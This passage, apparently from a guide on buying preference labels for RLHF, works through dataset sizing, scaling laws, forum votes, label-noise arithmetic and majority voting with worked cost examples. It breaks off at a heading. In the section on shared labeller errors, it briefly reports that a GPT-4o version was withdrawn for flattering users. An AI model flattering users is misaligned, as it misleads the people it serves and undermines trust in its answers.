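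The right number of comparisons can also depend on the task. *Olmo 3* (2025) used DPO on pairs of AI-written responses and found that performance peaked at different dataset sizes for different kinds of task, so the developers tuned the size. A developer who already has a large dataset may do better by training on part of it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also found that a combination of almost all the popular public preference datasets did worse than the researchers' curated mixture.

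### More prompts or more answers to each prompt

A team can enlarge a dataset by adding prompts or by adding responses to existing prompts. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, compared the two using 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each. A dataset of 55,000 examples, for instance, could contain five solutions to every question or 40 solutions to an eighth of them. When datasets were the same size, the reward model trained on more questions was consistently better at picking a correct solution from several candidates. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost in a straight line as they added questions.

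This experiment didn't use human preferences, because mathematics has correct answers. The result still fits the earlier argument about coverage, since a second pair of answers to the same prompt adds less variety than a new prompt does. New prompts cost more, but they are usually worth the extra money. If the team in the example pays $2 to prepare a comparison and $4 to label it, reusing a prompt saves at most $2 of the $6.

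Hou and colleagues also collected over 200,000 prompts to test whether more prompts help in the later step, when the language model trains against a finished reward model. Scores from the reward model kept rising, but performance on most reasoning tests improved quickly and then almost stopped. These prompts need no human labels, so the ones that add little mainly waste computing time. But the plateau shows that a shortage of labelled comparisons isn't the only possible limit on the final model. Training against the same 32-billion-parameter reward model also helped a larger language model less, with an average gain on reasoning tasks of 1.9% at 200 billion parameters, compared with 4.4% at 9 billion.

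### The square-root-log law

Accuracy is only a step towards what the developer wants, which is better answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. Their answer is that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The theoretical ceiling is

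gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ measures how much quality varies between responses, K is how far the language model may move from its starting point (the distance that the RLHF penalty restrains), and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The derivation treats the quality of each possible response as a random draw from a bell curve. Picking a response with no information about any of them gives average quality on average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels provide no information about any others. At best, the data can identify the best relevant response among those 2M.

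The best of n random draws improves very slowly as n grows. On average, the best of 10 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. This average can't exceed √(2 log n) standard deviations, which is where the square root and the logarithm come from.

The term K sets a separate limit. A language model that must stay close to its starting point can't switch entirely to the best response, even if the data is sufficient to identify it. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted distance should grow at the same rate as log M. A smaller distance leaves some of the collected information unused, and a larger one risks over-optimization.

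They also prove that a team can get close to the ceiling by taking √(2M) responses and comparing every pair once. With 20,000 comparisons, that means 200 responses, and correct labels give a complete ranking of them. Since the logarithm of √(2M) is half the logarithm of 2M, the gain for large M is smaller than the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2.

The experiment used a reward model with 70 billion parameters, instead of people, to label the comparisons and as the standard of true quality. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from a public chat dataset and generated 600 responses to each, arranged in 300 pairs. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons per prompt. The reward models trained on these comparisons then chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each M, the researchers recorded the highest true quality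 that this selection reached.

For the smallest reward model, the new law, which uses the square root of log M (where M is the number of comparisons), explained 99.2% of the variation in the results (R² = 0.992). Plain log M explained 99.0%, the square root of M 80.3%, and M itself 57.1%. The data clearly rules out gains proportional to M but barely distinguishes the new law from plain log M. Plain log M fit slightly better when the smallest reward model learned from noisy labels. The new law fit better for the two larger reward models, and with noiseless labels the difference was statistically significant.

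Collecting 100,000 comparisons instead of 10,000 raises the team's cost from $60,000 to $600,000. The natural logarithm of M rises from 9.21 to 11.51, a factor of 1.25, and the square root of 1.25 is 1.12. The best achievable gain is therefore about 12% larger under the new law, whereas it would be 25% larger if it were proportional to log M.

Both percentages depend on the fitted curve having an intercept of zero, which makes the gain proportional to √(log M) or to log M. The actual fits allowed any intercept. With an unrestricted intercept, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons brings 35% of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000 under the √(log M) curve and 37% under the log M curve, so the choice of curve matters little to a buyer within this range.

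The theory also leaves out the main reason for training a reward model, which is that it can learn from some responses how to judge others. The derivation assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, but the experiment tested new prompts, so the good fit supports the formula more than the explanation for it. Most teams would also choose a different design. The experiment's smallest dataset had 600 comparisons on just two prompts, whereas a team would probably use 600 prompts, and the results of Hou and colleagues suggest that it would learn more that way. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and full training of a language model as the next things to test.

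### Forum votes as cheap feedback

Almost no one could afford to pay for 15 million human comparisons, but internet forums contain that many for free. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, into comparisons, using the question as the prompt and treating the answer with more net votes as the better response. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs, then tested them on other datasets.

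The gain from more data depended on the kind of judgment. Models of every size kept improving with more data on tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as those that contained planted errors or missed the question. Only the largest model improved consistently on tests where questions had a correct answer, including mathematics, code and factual knowledge. The smallest didn't improve on any of these tests, and the middle one got worse on some of the harder ones.

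On subjective preferences, more data brought no steady improvement at any model size, and performance soon levelled off or declined. The tests included choices by ordinary chatbot users, ratings by trained annotators, and judgments by GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues suspect that style is partly responsible. Early in training, their model matched 82% of the votes when the longer answer had won but only 57% when the shorter one had. The second figure rose slowly as the data grew, so the model was relying less on length. Many subjective tests still favour long answers, so a reward model that no longer does scores lower on them. But when the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, more data still didn't help, and they call the reason an open question.

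Subjective judgments did become easier to predict with more data in the summarization, helpfulness and Llama 2 results, which matters because RLHF is mainly used for qualities without a correct answer. In those projects, the training and test labels came from the same labellers, or similar ones working to the same instructions. StackExchange voters may want different things from chatbot users, in which case another million votes would only teach the model more about what those voters want. Shen and colleagues similarly found that larger datasets helped on held-out comparisons but often not on RewardBench. More data from one source reliably teaches a reward model about that source's preferences, so a buyer should first check that its labellers and users want the same things.

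Forum votes can still reduce the amount of feedback a team has to buy. Wang and colleagues took their model trained on forum votes and trained it further on ordinary preference datasets. With only 7,000 comparisons, training on the votes first raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 88.0% to 96.4%. With 800,000 comparisons, it raised the score only from 95.9% to 96.8%.

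The votes were a weaker substitute on the test of chatbot users' preferences. The model scored 64.9% with the votes and 7,000 comparisons, and 66.2% with 800,000 comparisons and no votes. The small and large datasets also differed in content, so these figures don't show how many purchased labels the votes could replace.

### Measuring the value of the next dollar

Published gains from doubling the number of comparisons vary by a factor of four or more, so a team needs to measure its own. To plot a learning curve, it can buy a first batch, train separate reward models on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of it, and test them all on the same held-out comparisons.

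Suppose the team buys 24,000 ordinary comparisons for $144,000, keeps 4,000 for testing and trains on the other 20,000. The smallest slice then has 2,000 comparisons, and reward models learn almost nothing from fewer than that. Comparisons that share a prompt should all go into training or all go into the test, because otherwise the model can score better on the test through familiarity with the prompt. The accuracy figures in this table are invented.

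| Share of training data | Comparisons | Cost | Accuracy | Points gained per extra $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | $12,000 | 62.0% | n/a |
| 25% | 5,000 | $30,000 | 64.1% | 1.17 |
| 50% | 10,000 | $60,000 | 65.5% | 0.47 |
| 100% | 20,000 | $120,000 | 66.8% | 0.22 |

The last doubling added 1.3 points. The next will cost $120,000 and the one after that $240,000. If each adds another 1.3 points, the gain per $10,000 will be 0.11 points for the first and about 0.05 for the second. The team can compare those figures with the gain from spending the same money elsewhere, for example by drawing a second curve for long expert conversations. It should apply the weights it chose for seriousness before comparing the two curves.

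Random error can easily hide a difference of one point. If two reward models disagree on 15% of the 4,000 test comparisons, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.6 points, so a gain of 1.3 points is only just distinguishable from chance. The team can get a steadier estimate than the last two results alone provide by drawing the smaller slices several times and fitting a line through all the results against the logarithm of dataset size.

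Such curves can differ a lot between public datasets. Shen and colleagues found that 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of the accuracy from the full dataset, while SafeRLHF needed at least half. Reaching 95% of the full accuracy means losing more than 5% of the improvement over guessing. If the full dataset gives 70% accuracy, 95% of that is 66.5%. Guessing gives 50%, so the smaller dataset loses 3.5 of the 20 points gained by training on the full one.

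A flat curve doesn't always mean that the team should stop buying comparisons, because the reward model may be too small to use the extra data, as the smallest WorldPM model was on questions with correct answers. The team can check this by repeating the test with a larger reward model, which takes computing time but no new labels. The team should also plot the curve for a test of real user requests judged by people outside the labelling project, since a curve can rise on the labellers' own comparisons and stay flat elsewhere.

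Even then, a better reward model may not produce a better language model, as Malik and colleagues found. Before placing a large second order, the team can train two language models, one using a reward model trained on half the batch and the other using a reward model trained on all of it. Having people compare 2,000 pairs of their answers would cost about $8,000 at $4 a label. If the language model trained with all the data wins only half the time, the second $60,000 of training comparisons probably made little difference that users would notice.

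## How much damage wrong labels do

When two of InstructGPT's contractors judged the same pair of answers, they chose the same one about 73% of the time. The remaining 27% or so isn't the share of labels that are wrong, because two people who agree may both be wrong, and when they disagree, one of them has picked the better response.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose one response in every comparison really is better, and each of two labellers independently picks it with probability p. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

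agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement rate − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 73% then means each labeller is right about 84% of the time, so the noise rate is 16%. At 63%, the lowest rate Casper and colleagues cite, each labeller is right about 76% of the time. The hypothetical team's noise rate of 25% corresponds to an agreement rate of 62.5%.

The formula assumes that both people are equally reliable. If one of them is a researcher who is always right, the agreement rate equals the labeller's accuracy, so 63% agreement means a noise rate of 37%.

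The formula also assumes that all comparisons are equally hard. Suppose every labeller gets the easy half of a batch right and guesses on the other half. Two labellers will agree 75% of the time, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 85%, but their true accuracy is 75%. Shared errors can distort the result even more. Two labellers who always pick the longer response agree every time, however often the shorter one is better. Real differences in taste have the opposite effect, because they lower agreement even when nobody has made a mistake.

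The equation has a second solution, in which labellers agree with each other at the same rate but are right only 16% of the time. Accuracy that low usually seems absurd, but labels can be less accurate than random guesses. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared people's labels with the true reward on two datasets in which a robot hand handles a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of cases on one dataset and 55% on the other. Carelessness alone would produce at most about 50%, so the labellers were probably judging something that the reward didn't measure.

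### The price of random errors

If 100 people label the same comparison correctly, the better response wins by 100 votes. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, the better response gets 100 × (1 − e) votes and the other gets 100 × e, so the lead shrinks to 100 × (1 − 2e). When e is 25%, the lead is 50 votes.

The same factor explains why, at this noise rate, a one-point gain in a reward model's measured accuracy reflects a true gain of two points. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the rule, which Angluin and Laird published in 1988:

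disagreement with the labels = e + (1 − 2e) × true error rate

If labels are wrong at random at a rate e below 50%, the model with the fewest true errors still disagrees least with the labels, on average. Random errors make that model harder to identify, though, because they shrink the measured differences between models. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many labels, since chance variation in a measured rate falls with the square root of the number of labels. In general, it takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many noisy labels to match clean ones.

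| Noise rate | Remaining signal (1 − 2e) | Noisy labels needed to replace one clean label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 16% | 0.68 | 2.2 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 4 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.10 | 100 |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same multiplier for a version of DPO that corrects for noise. The proof assumes that every label has the same known chance of being wrong, that the model has a simple mathematical form, and that the starting model's responses are varied enough to learn from. People make more mistakes on close calls, so real labels break at least the first assumption, and the table is only a rough guide.

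By this rule, the team's 100,000 ordinary comparisons are worth about 25,000 with perfect labels. If more careful work cut the noise rate from 25% to 15%, the same 100,000 would be worth 49,000. The team could then pay up to $11.76 per comparison, instead of $6, and still break even.

### What wrong labels do to the language model

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured how much wrong labels harm the final model. The researchers treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, so that they knew exactly which labels were wrong. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these into four pairs. Some prompts were Reddit posts to summarize and others were conversations with an assistant.

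They corrupted the labels in three ways. The first flipped labels completely at random. The second made errors more likely when the two scores were close, as human errors are. The third added a random error to each score before comparing them, to imitate an imperfect reward model. They trained the small model with DPO at noise rates from 5% to 50%, then used the large reward model to count how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

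Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise reduced this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could reduce it by 20 to 30 points. The damage may accelerate because the number of noisy labels needed to replace a clean one grows faster as noise increases. In the table above, that number rises from 1.6 to 2.8 between 10% and 20% noise, and from 11 to 100 between 35% and 45%.

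Training still helped at a noise rate of 45%, where the win rate stayed above 50%. At a noise rate of 50%, where the labels contain no information, the trained model did worse than the starting model. The three kinds of error did similar harm at the same noise rate.

Gao and colleagues also tried to limit the damage. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help and sometimes hurt. Dropping comparisons with close scores did help when errors were concentrated among them, even when this removed over half the data. It didn't help when labels were flipped completely at random, because the remaining comparisons had the same share of errors as before. The filter used the true scores, which a real team doesn't have, so the results show the most such filtering could achieve.

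The exact numbers may not carry over to a modern chatbot, because the models were small and the same reward model both supplied the correct labels and evaluated the results. The steepening is more likely to carry over, since it also follows from the mathematics.

### Why a reward model can look unharmed

Shen and colleagues found much less damage when they flipped labels at random in four public datasets. They report that their reward models' accuracy held up until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their original accuracy, and 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90%.

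As with the learning curves, the percentage of accuracy kept understates the loss, because guessing alone is right 50% of the time. A reward model that starts at 75% accuracy loses a fifth of its gain over guessing if it keeps 93% of that accuracy, and nearly two-thirds if it keeps 79%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that replacing half the training labels with random ones, which makes about a quarter of them wrong, reduced average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%, a loss of a quarter of the gain over guessing.

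Label noise seems to reduce the accuracy of reward models less than the win rate of language models. Shen and colleagues' explanation is that, as they flipped more labels, the reward models' predictions moved towards 50%, but most stayed on the correct side of it. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, so a correct prediction of 51% counts as much as one of 99%.

Suppose 90% of labels favour response A over response B. If 30% of the labels are then flipped at random, A's share falls to 66% (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). A is still ahead, so accuracy doesn't change, but under the Bradley–Terry formula the difference between the two responses' scores falls from 2.20 to 0.66.

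When the language model trains against a reward model, a smaller difference in score offsets less of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the language model changes less. With DPO and β at 0.5, the value that Gao and colleagues used, training on clean labels would stop once the model had multiplied the odds of A over B by 81. With 30% of labels flipped, it would stop at about 3.8. A developer can lower the penalty to compensate, but this also amplifies the effect of random errors in the scores.

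This probably accounts for much of the gap between the two studies, though neither tested it directly, and they used different models and data. A team that checks only its reward model's accuracy could therefore miss damage to the language model. A calibration score, which measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, can also be misleading, because a model that gave every response a 50% chance would have no mismatch. Flipping 30% of the labels in one dataset improved this score, reducing the average mismatch from 0.183 to 0.086.

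A model's tolerance for noise also depends on the comparisons. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that accuracy stays high over a wide range of noise rates when the model's internal representations clearly separate the cases it has to tell apart. When the representations overlap, accuracy falls at lower noise rates, and the amount of data needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the noise rate.

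Researchers tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping up to half the labels on simple statements about how an AI would behave. Models tolerated more wrong labels on the kind of statement they represented more distinctly. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions also tolerated more than the version without that training, and a 3-billion-parameter model tolerated the least. These tasks are much simpler than judging two long answers, but the result suggests that wrong labels do the most harm in subtle comparisons, where labellers are also most likely to make mistakes.

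### Training methods that allow for errors

Developers can also change the training formula. If the noise rate is e, the method of Chowdhury and colleagues replaces the usual penalty for each label with

((1 − e) × penalty for the label − e × penalty for the opposite label) / (1 − 2e)

At a noise rate of 25%, the corrected penalty is 1.5 times the penalty for the given label minus 0.5 times the penalty for the opposite label. Averaged over the three-quarters of labels that are right and the quarter that are wrong, this equals the penalty that clean labels would have given. Because this holds only on average, the method still needs more data than it would with clean labels.

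The researchers tested the corrected version of DPO by training a model to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with 40% of the labels flipped. On a scale from 0 to 1, ordinary DPO scored 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with the noisy ones. With the noisy labels, the corrected version scored 0.99, and an older method, which only makes the model less confident in every label, scored 0.83. However, writing positive reviews is an easy task, and the researchers gave the method the right noise rate, which real teams have to estimate or look for by trying several values.

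Newer methods try to find the bad labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, train a reward model while ignoring labels that conflict with those on similar responses. On a safety dataset with artificial errors, the method reduced the average squared error of the scores from 0.089 to 0.057, compared with 0.062 for the best of 15 existing methods. When the researchers used the reward model to train a language model, the language model's safety score on one test rose only from 0.727 to 0.745.

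Methods for handling wrong labels have drawbacks. *PORT* (2026) notes that filtering with an existing reward model requires extra computing, can introduce that model's mistakes, and may discard a whole comparison when only part of it is faulty. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that ordinary DPO beat the noise-resistant versions when the labels were clean. A team should therefore estimate how many of its labels are wrong before choosing one of these methods.

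That estimate can be hard to make. Pan and colleagues used an automatic tool to flag suspicious labels in public datasets. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 4% of those in HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in the same series as HelpSteer2. Im and Li cite an estimate of 25% to 30% for HH-RLHF. An automatic tool, like the reweighting method described earlier, may mistake unusual comparisons for wrong labels.

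### Errors that labellers share

The errors discussed so far are slips, such as a misreading or a wrong click, and more labels can make up for them. When Aouad and colleagues used labels that were 33.6% wrong, the reward models improved along the same curve as with clean labels, though they seemed to need more comparisons before the pattern became clear.

More labels can't correct an error that most labellers make in the same situation. Suppose the better response is the longer one in half of all comparisons, and labellers choose the better response 90% of the time when it is longer but only 40% of the time when it is shorter. Overall, 35% of their labels are wrong. If these errors were random, collecting about 11 times as many labels as would be needed without errors would make up for them. But because the errors favour longer responses, a reward model trained on unlimited labels learns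 to score the longer response higher every time, and is right only half the time.

This reward model would look good on the usual checks. It matches 75% of held-out labels, while a perfect judge of quality matches only 65%. Two of the labellers would agree 67% of the time, from which the formula estimates that 79% of labels are correct, when the true figure is 65%.

A low average noise rate can hide a high error rate in one kind of comparison. Diochnos proves that enough labels still lead to the right model even if an adversary chooses which labels to flip, provided that the adversary gets the chance to flip each label with the same probability, below 50%. Errors that labellers share can violate this condition. If 5% of comparisons concern medicines, and labellers are wrong in 60% of those and never elsewhere, the overall noise rate is just 3%, but the reward model still learns the wrong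 preferences about medicines.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes earlier findings that labellers as a group often favour longer responses, although individuals differ. Labellers may also favour a confident tone or an answer that flatters the user. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users.

Gao and colleagues simulated three kinds of noise, none of which was a shared bias, so their finding that the kind of error hardly matters doesn't apply here. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their noise-resistant training method could fail when errors follow a consistent pattern, as they do here. In the example above, the labels that conflict with similar ones would often be correct votes for a shorter answer, and the method might discard them.

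### Disagreement without error

People can also disagree because they want different things. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets that kept each person's label. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four labellers each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Excluding cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, labellers preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons.

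The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. The amount of detail contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, two answers about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements. Factual and other errors in the responses contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

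Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not from labelling mistakes. Applying their categories took judgment, and the researchers agreed only moderately on how to do it. For example, a labeller who says an answer is too long may also have skimmed it and missed a correct point near the end. But if the finding is even roughly right, a noise rate calculated from agreement will be too high for many open-ended tasks.

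Collecting more labels will measure these disagreements more precisely but won't resolve them. The standard reward models in this study often favoured one response almost as strongly when labellers were divided as when they agreed, even after training on every individual label. They were slightly worse than chance at identifying the comparisons that divided labellers.

The researchers also trained reward models that predict a range of opinions for each response, whereas a majority vote would discard the minority's view. These models were about as good as standard reward models at picking the preferred response and somewhat better at spotting disagreement. Given one divisive comparison and one where labellers agreed, the best of them would identify the divisive one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That could help a team find comparisons worth reading, but it isn't accurate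 enough to sort them automatically.

### Telling the causes apart in a batch

An agreement rate can't distinguish these causes, but repeated labels and comparisons with known answers can.

| Cause | The same person labels it again | Two people label it | The better response is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Choice often changes | They often disagree | Errors occur in every kind of comparison |
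| Shared bias | Choice rarely changes | They mostly agree | Errors cluster where the bias points the wrong way |
| Real difference in preference | Choice rarely changes | They disagree | Often no single answer is better |

Suppose the hypothetical team takes 500 ordinary comparisons that already have one label. It gets a label from a second person, then asks both people to judge the same comparisons again a few weeks later, with the responses in the opposite order. Each person makes the same choice 90% of the time, but the two agree with each other only 70% of the time. If slips were the only problem, they would agree with each other 90% of the time as well. Let d be the share of comparisons on which their settled views differ. Then

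0.9 × (1 − d) + 0.1 × d = 0.7

and d is 25%. Most of their disagreement therefore comes from different views. Some may remember their earlier answers, which would make slips look rarer than they are, so the team should mix the repeats in with new work. It should also read a sample of the disagreements, because consistent views can differ for bad reasons. One labeller may have misunderstood the instructions, for instance.

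To look for shared bias, the team can have experts identify the better response in 400 other comparisons, chosen so that the better response is longer in half of them and shorter in the rest. If labellers are right 88% of the time when the better response is longer and 62% when it is shorter, the gap of 26 points is far larger than its standard error of about 4. The team can test for other biases in the same way, for example by pairing a cautious correct answer with a confident wrong one, or an answer that corrects the user's mistake with one that goes along with it.

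The repeated labels cost $6,000 at $4 each and the expert checks cost $16,000 at $40 each, together less than 4% of the team's $600,000. If labellers are wrong more than half the time in any of these groups, the team should fix the instructions or change the labellers before buying more labels of that kind.

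## One label or several for each comparison

A team can correct some wrong labels by asking several people to judge the same comparison and keeping the majority's choice. But each extra label spends money that could have gone to a new comparison.

### What a vote of three buys

Suppose three people judge a comparison independently and each is right 75% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.75³, or 42.2%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, which is also 42.2%. The majority is therefore right 84.4% of the time, and the noise rate falls from 25% to 15.6%.

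Under the signal rule, a label with noise rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² clean labels, so a single label is worth 0.25 clean labels and a majority vote of three is worth 0.473. The vote takes three times as many labels but is worth only 1.9 times as much, so single labels would be the better choice if comparisons cost nothing to prepare. Preparation costs make the vote more attractive, because the team pays them once per comparison, however many people judge it.

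With three labels, an ordinary comparison costs the hypothetical team $14 ($2 to prepare it and $4 per label), so $600,000 buys 42,857 comparisons instead of the 100,000 it would buy with single labels. These are worth about 20,300 clean labels, compared with 25,000 for single labels. A long expert conversation costs $180 with three labels ($60 to prepare it and $40 per label), so the budget buys 3,333 instead of 6,000. In this case, voting is slightly better than single labels, worth about 1,580 clean labels compared with 1,500.

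To find the break-even point, let c be the cost of preparing a comparison, measured in labels. The two plans give equal value for money when

0.25 / (c + 1) = 0.473 / (c + 3)

which makes c about 1.25. Preparation costs half a label for an ordinary comparison and one and a half labels for a long conversation, so they fall on opposite sides. The break-even point rises with the labellers' accuracy, because a vote then has fewer errors to correct.

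| Each labeller is right | Majority of three is right | Three labels win if preparation costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 0.7 labels |
| 75% | 84.4% | 1.25 labels |
| 84% | 93.1% | 2.3 labels |
| 90% | 97.2% | 4.1 labels |

### Asking for a third opinion only after a disagreement

When the first two labellers agree, a third can't change the majority vote. At 75% accuracy, two labellers agree 62.5% of the time. A team that pays for a third label only after a disagreement gets the same result with an average of 2.375 labels per comparison instead of 3.

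The team could also collect only two labels for each comparison and discard the comparisons where the labels differ. Both people are right in 56.25% of comparisons and both are wrong in 6.25%, so 90% of the labels the team keeps would be right.

| Plan | Ordinary comparisons bought | Worth in clean labels | Long conversations bought | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 100,000 | 25,000 | 6,000 | 1,500 |
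| Two labels, discard disagreements | 60,000 | 24,000 | 4,286 | 1,710 |
| Three labels, majority vote | 42,857 | 20,300 | 3,333 | 1,580 |
| Two labels, third only if they disagree | 52,174 | 24,700 | 3,871 | 1,830 |

For the long conversations, the last plan is worth 22% more than single labels. For ordinary comparisons the two are almost equal, but single labels are the better choice because they cover nearly twice as many prompts, and the signal rule doesn't account for the rare situations that a smaller sample would miss.

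### When a vote corrects fewer errors

The figure of 84.4% assumes that all comparisons are equally hard. If labellers are right 90% of the time on half of them and 60% on the rest, their average is still 75%, but a majority vote of three is right only 81% of the time. If they always get the easy half right and guess on the hard half, the vote is right 75% of the time, the same as one person.

Voting makes a shared bias worse. In the earlier example, labellers were right 90% of the time when the better response was longer and 40% when it was shorter. A majority vote of three labellers raises the first figure to 97.2% and lowers the second to 35.2%. Average accuracy rises from 65% to 66.2%, but the vote requires three times as many labels.

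There is a little evidence on how much voting helps with real preferences. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite figures from OpenAI's summarization project, in which labellers agreed 72% of the time. Taking the most common choice of three labellers raised agreement to 77%. If that figure compares the vote with one further labeller, it is close to the roughly 78% that independent errors would give. If all the disagreements had been guesses on close calls, voting would not have raised agreement.

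### Learning who is reliable from single labels

The trade-off is older than RLHF. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis showed in *Get Another Label?* (2008) that the value of repeated labels depends on how much a new example costs relative to a label. In later work with Jing Wang, they found that repeated labels help only when the labellers' accuracy is below some threshold.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, proved a result of this kind for a method that can tell careful workers from careless ones even when no two workers label the same example. The method first trains a model on the raw labels. It then compares each worker's labels with the model's predictions, because workers who guess should disagree with the model more often than careful workers do. Finally, it retrains the model, giving more weight to labels from workers who appear reliable.

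Their theorem puts an upper limit on the method's error. If new examples are free and the total number of labels is fixed, the limit is lowest with one label per example whenever workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. The hypothetical team's labellers are right only 75% of the time, but the team may still not need repeated labels, because the actual error can be well below the limit. Under the signal rule, single labels are better than a vote of three at any accuracy when preparation is free, and in the experiments they also did better at accuracies well below the threshold.

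In one experiment, 100 simulated workers labelled images in ten categories. About one worker in five was always right and the others guessed, so only about 28% of labels were correct. For a fixed number of labels, the new method still did best with one label per image. An older method, which rates workers only by comparing them with each other, did better with five labels per image than with one. The researchers also used real crowd workers' labels for objects in photographs, and one label per image again gave the best results.

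Applying this method to preferences is risky because it assumes that a worker is equally reliable on every example of the same category, and it can give less weight to workers who don't share their colleagues' bias. The method also needs many labels from each worker. With 40 workers, the proof requires about 1.8 million labels for 95% confidence, although the image experiments worked with about 500 per worker.

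### Keeping every label instead of the majority's choice

A team that has paid for several labels on each comparison can train on all of them or only on the majority choice. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022; revised October 2026) compares the two approaches mathematically, assuming that all labelers apply the same underlying standard and are more consistent on clearer cases, much as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

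If the training formula correctly describes how people label, keeping every label is better than reducing them to a majority vote. With m labels per example, the variance of the result, a measure of its random error, falls roughly in proportion to 1/m when every label is kept, but only in proportion to 1/√m with majority votes. Keeping all of sixteen labels would therefore cut the variance by a factor of about 16, instead of about 4 with majority votes.

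Voting becomes the better method when the formula is wrong, for example because it treats all labellers alike when they differ in reliability. Extra labels then barely reduce the variance if the team keeps them all, but with voting the variance still falls in proportion to 1/√m. Voting is therefore safer for a team that doesn't trust its model of the labellers.

Votes also make a model overconfident about how many people would agree with it, because the differences between its scores grow roughly with the square root of the number of votes behind each training label. If three in four people prefer response A, the correct difference in score is 1.1. With 16 votes per label, the model might learn a difference of about 4.4, which corresponds to 99% of people preferring A.

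These results are for large numbers of labels per comparison, and the difference is smaller with three. If each label is right 75% of the time, a unanimous vote is right 96% of the time and the majority in a split vote is right 75% of the time. Giving unanimous votes more weight in training makes the 3,333 long conversations worth about 1,730 clean labels instead of 1,580. It makes the 42,857 ordinary comparisons worth 22,200 clean labels, which is still less than 100,000 single labels are worth.

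### Experiments with a fixed number of labels

*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) provides the most direct test. It used 12,000 labels either to label 12,000 examples once each or to label 4,000 examples three times each and take the majority vote. The tasks were spotting offensive language, judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment and answering questions about news articles. The study covered 11 combinations of model and task, using three models with up to 750 million parameters.

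Single labels gave better results in all 11, by an average of 1.1 to 1.8 points depending on the task. Some of these gaps are smaller than the variation between training runs, but the consistency is hard to attribute to chance. The researchers also trained on all 12,000 examples with high-quality labels, most of which would take three to five judgments each. This raised the averages by only 0.5 to 1.5 points over single labels.

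A newer simulation also favours spreading labels out, though it is further from RLHF. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, used conversations in which several people had labelled the emotion in each turn. A model was given some of the labels for one turn and predicted how a panel would label the next. The researchers compared spreading a limited number of labels evenly with giving some turns three labels and the rest none. Spreading them gave better predictions in all 15 combinations of dataset and label budget, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

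Part of that advantage comes from the study's design, since the model had to make predictions even for turns with no labels. Leaving a prompt out of the training data doesn't carry the same penalty in RLHF. A separate experiment in the study measured how well the labels on a turn predicted another person's label on the same turn. The second label improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as the first.

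A new example never cost more than a label in these experiments, so the results support single labels for ordinary comparisons but have little bearing on the long conversations.

### Relabelling only the suspicious comparisons

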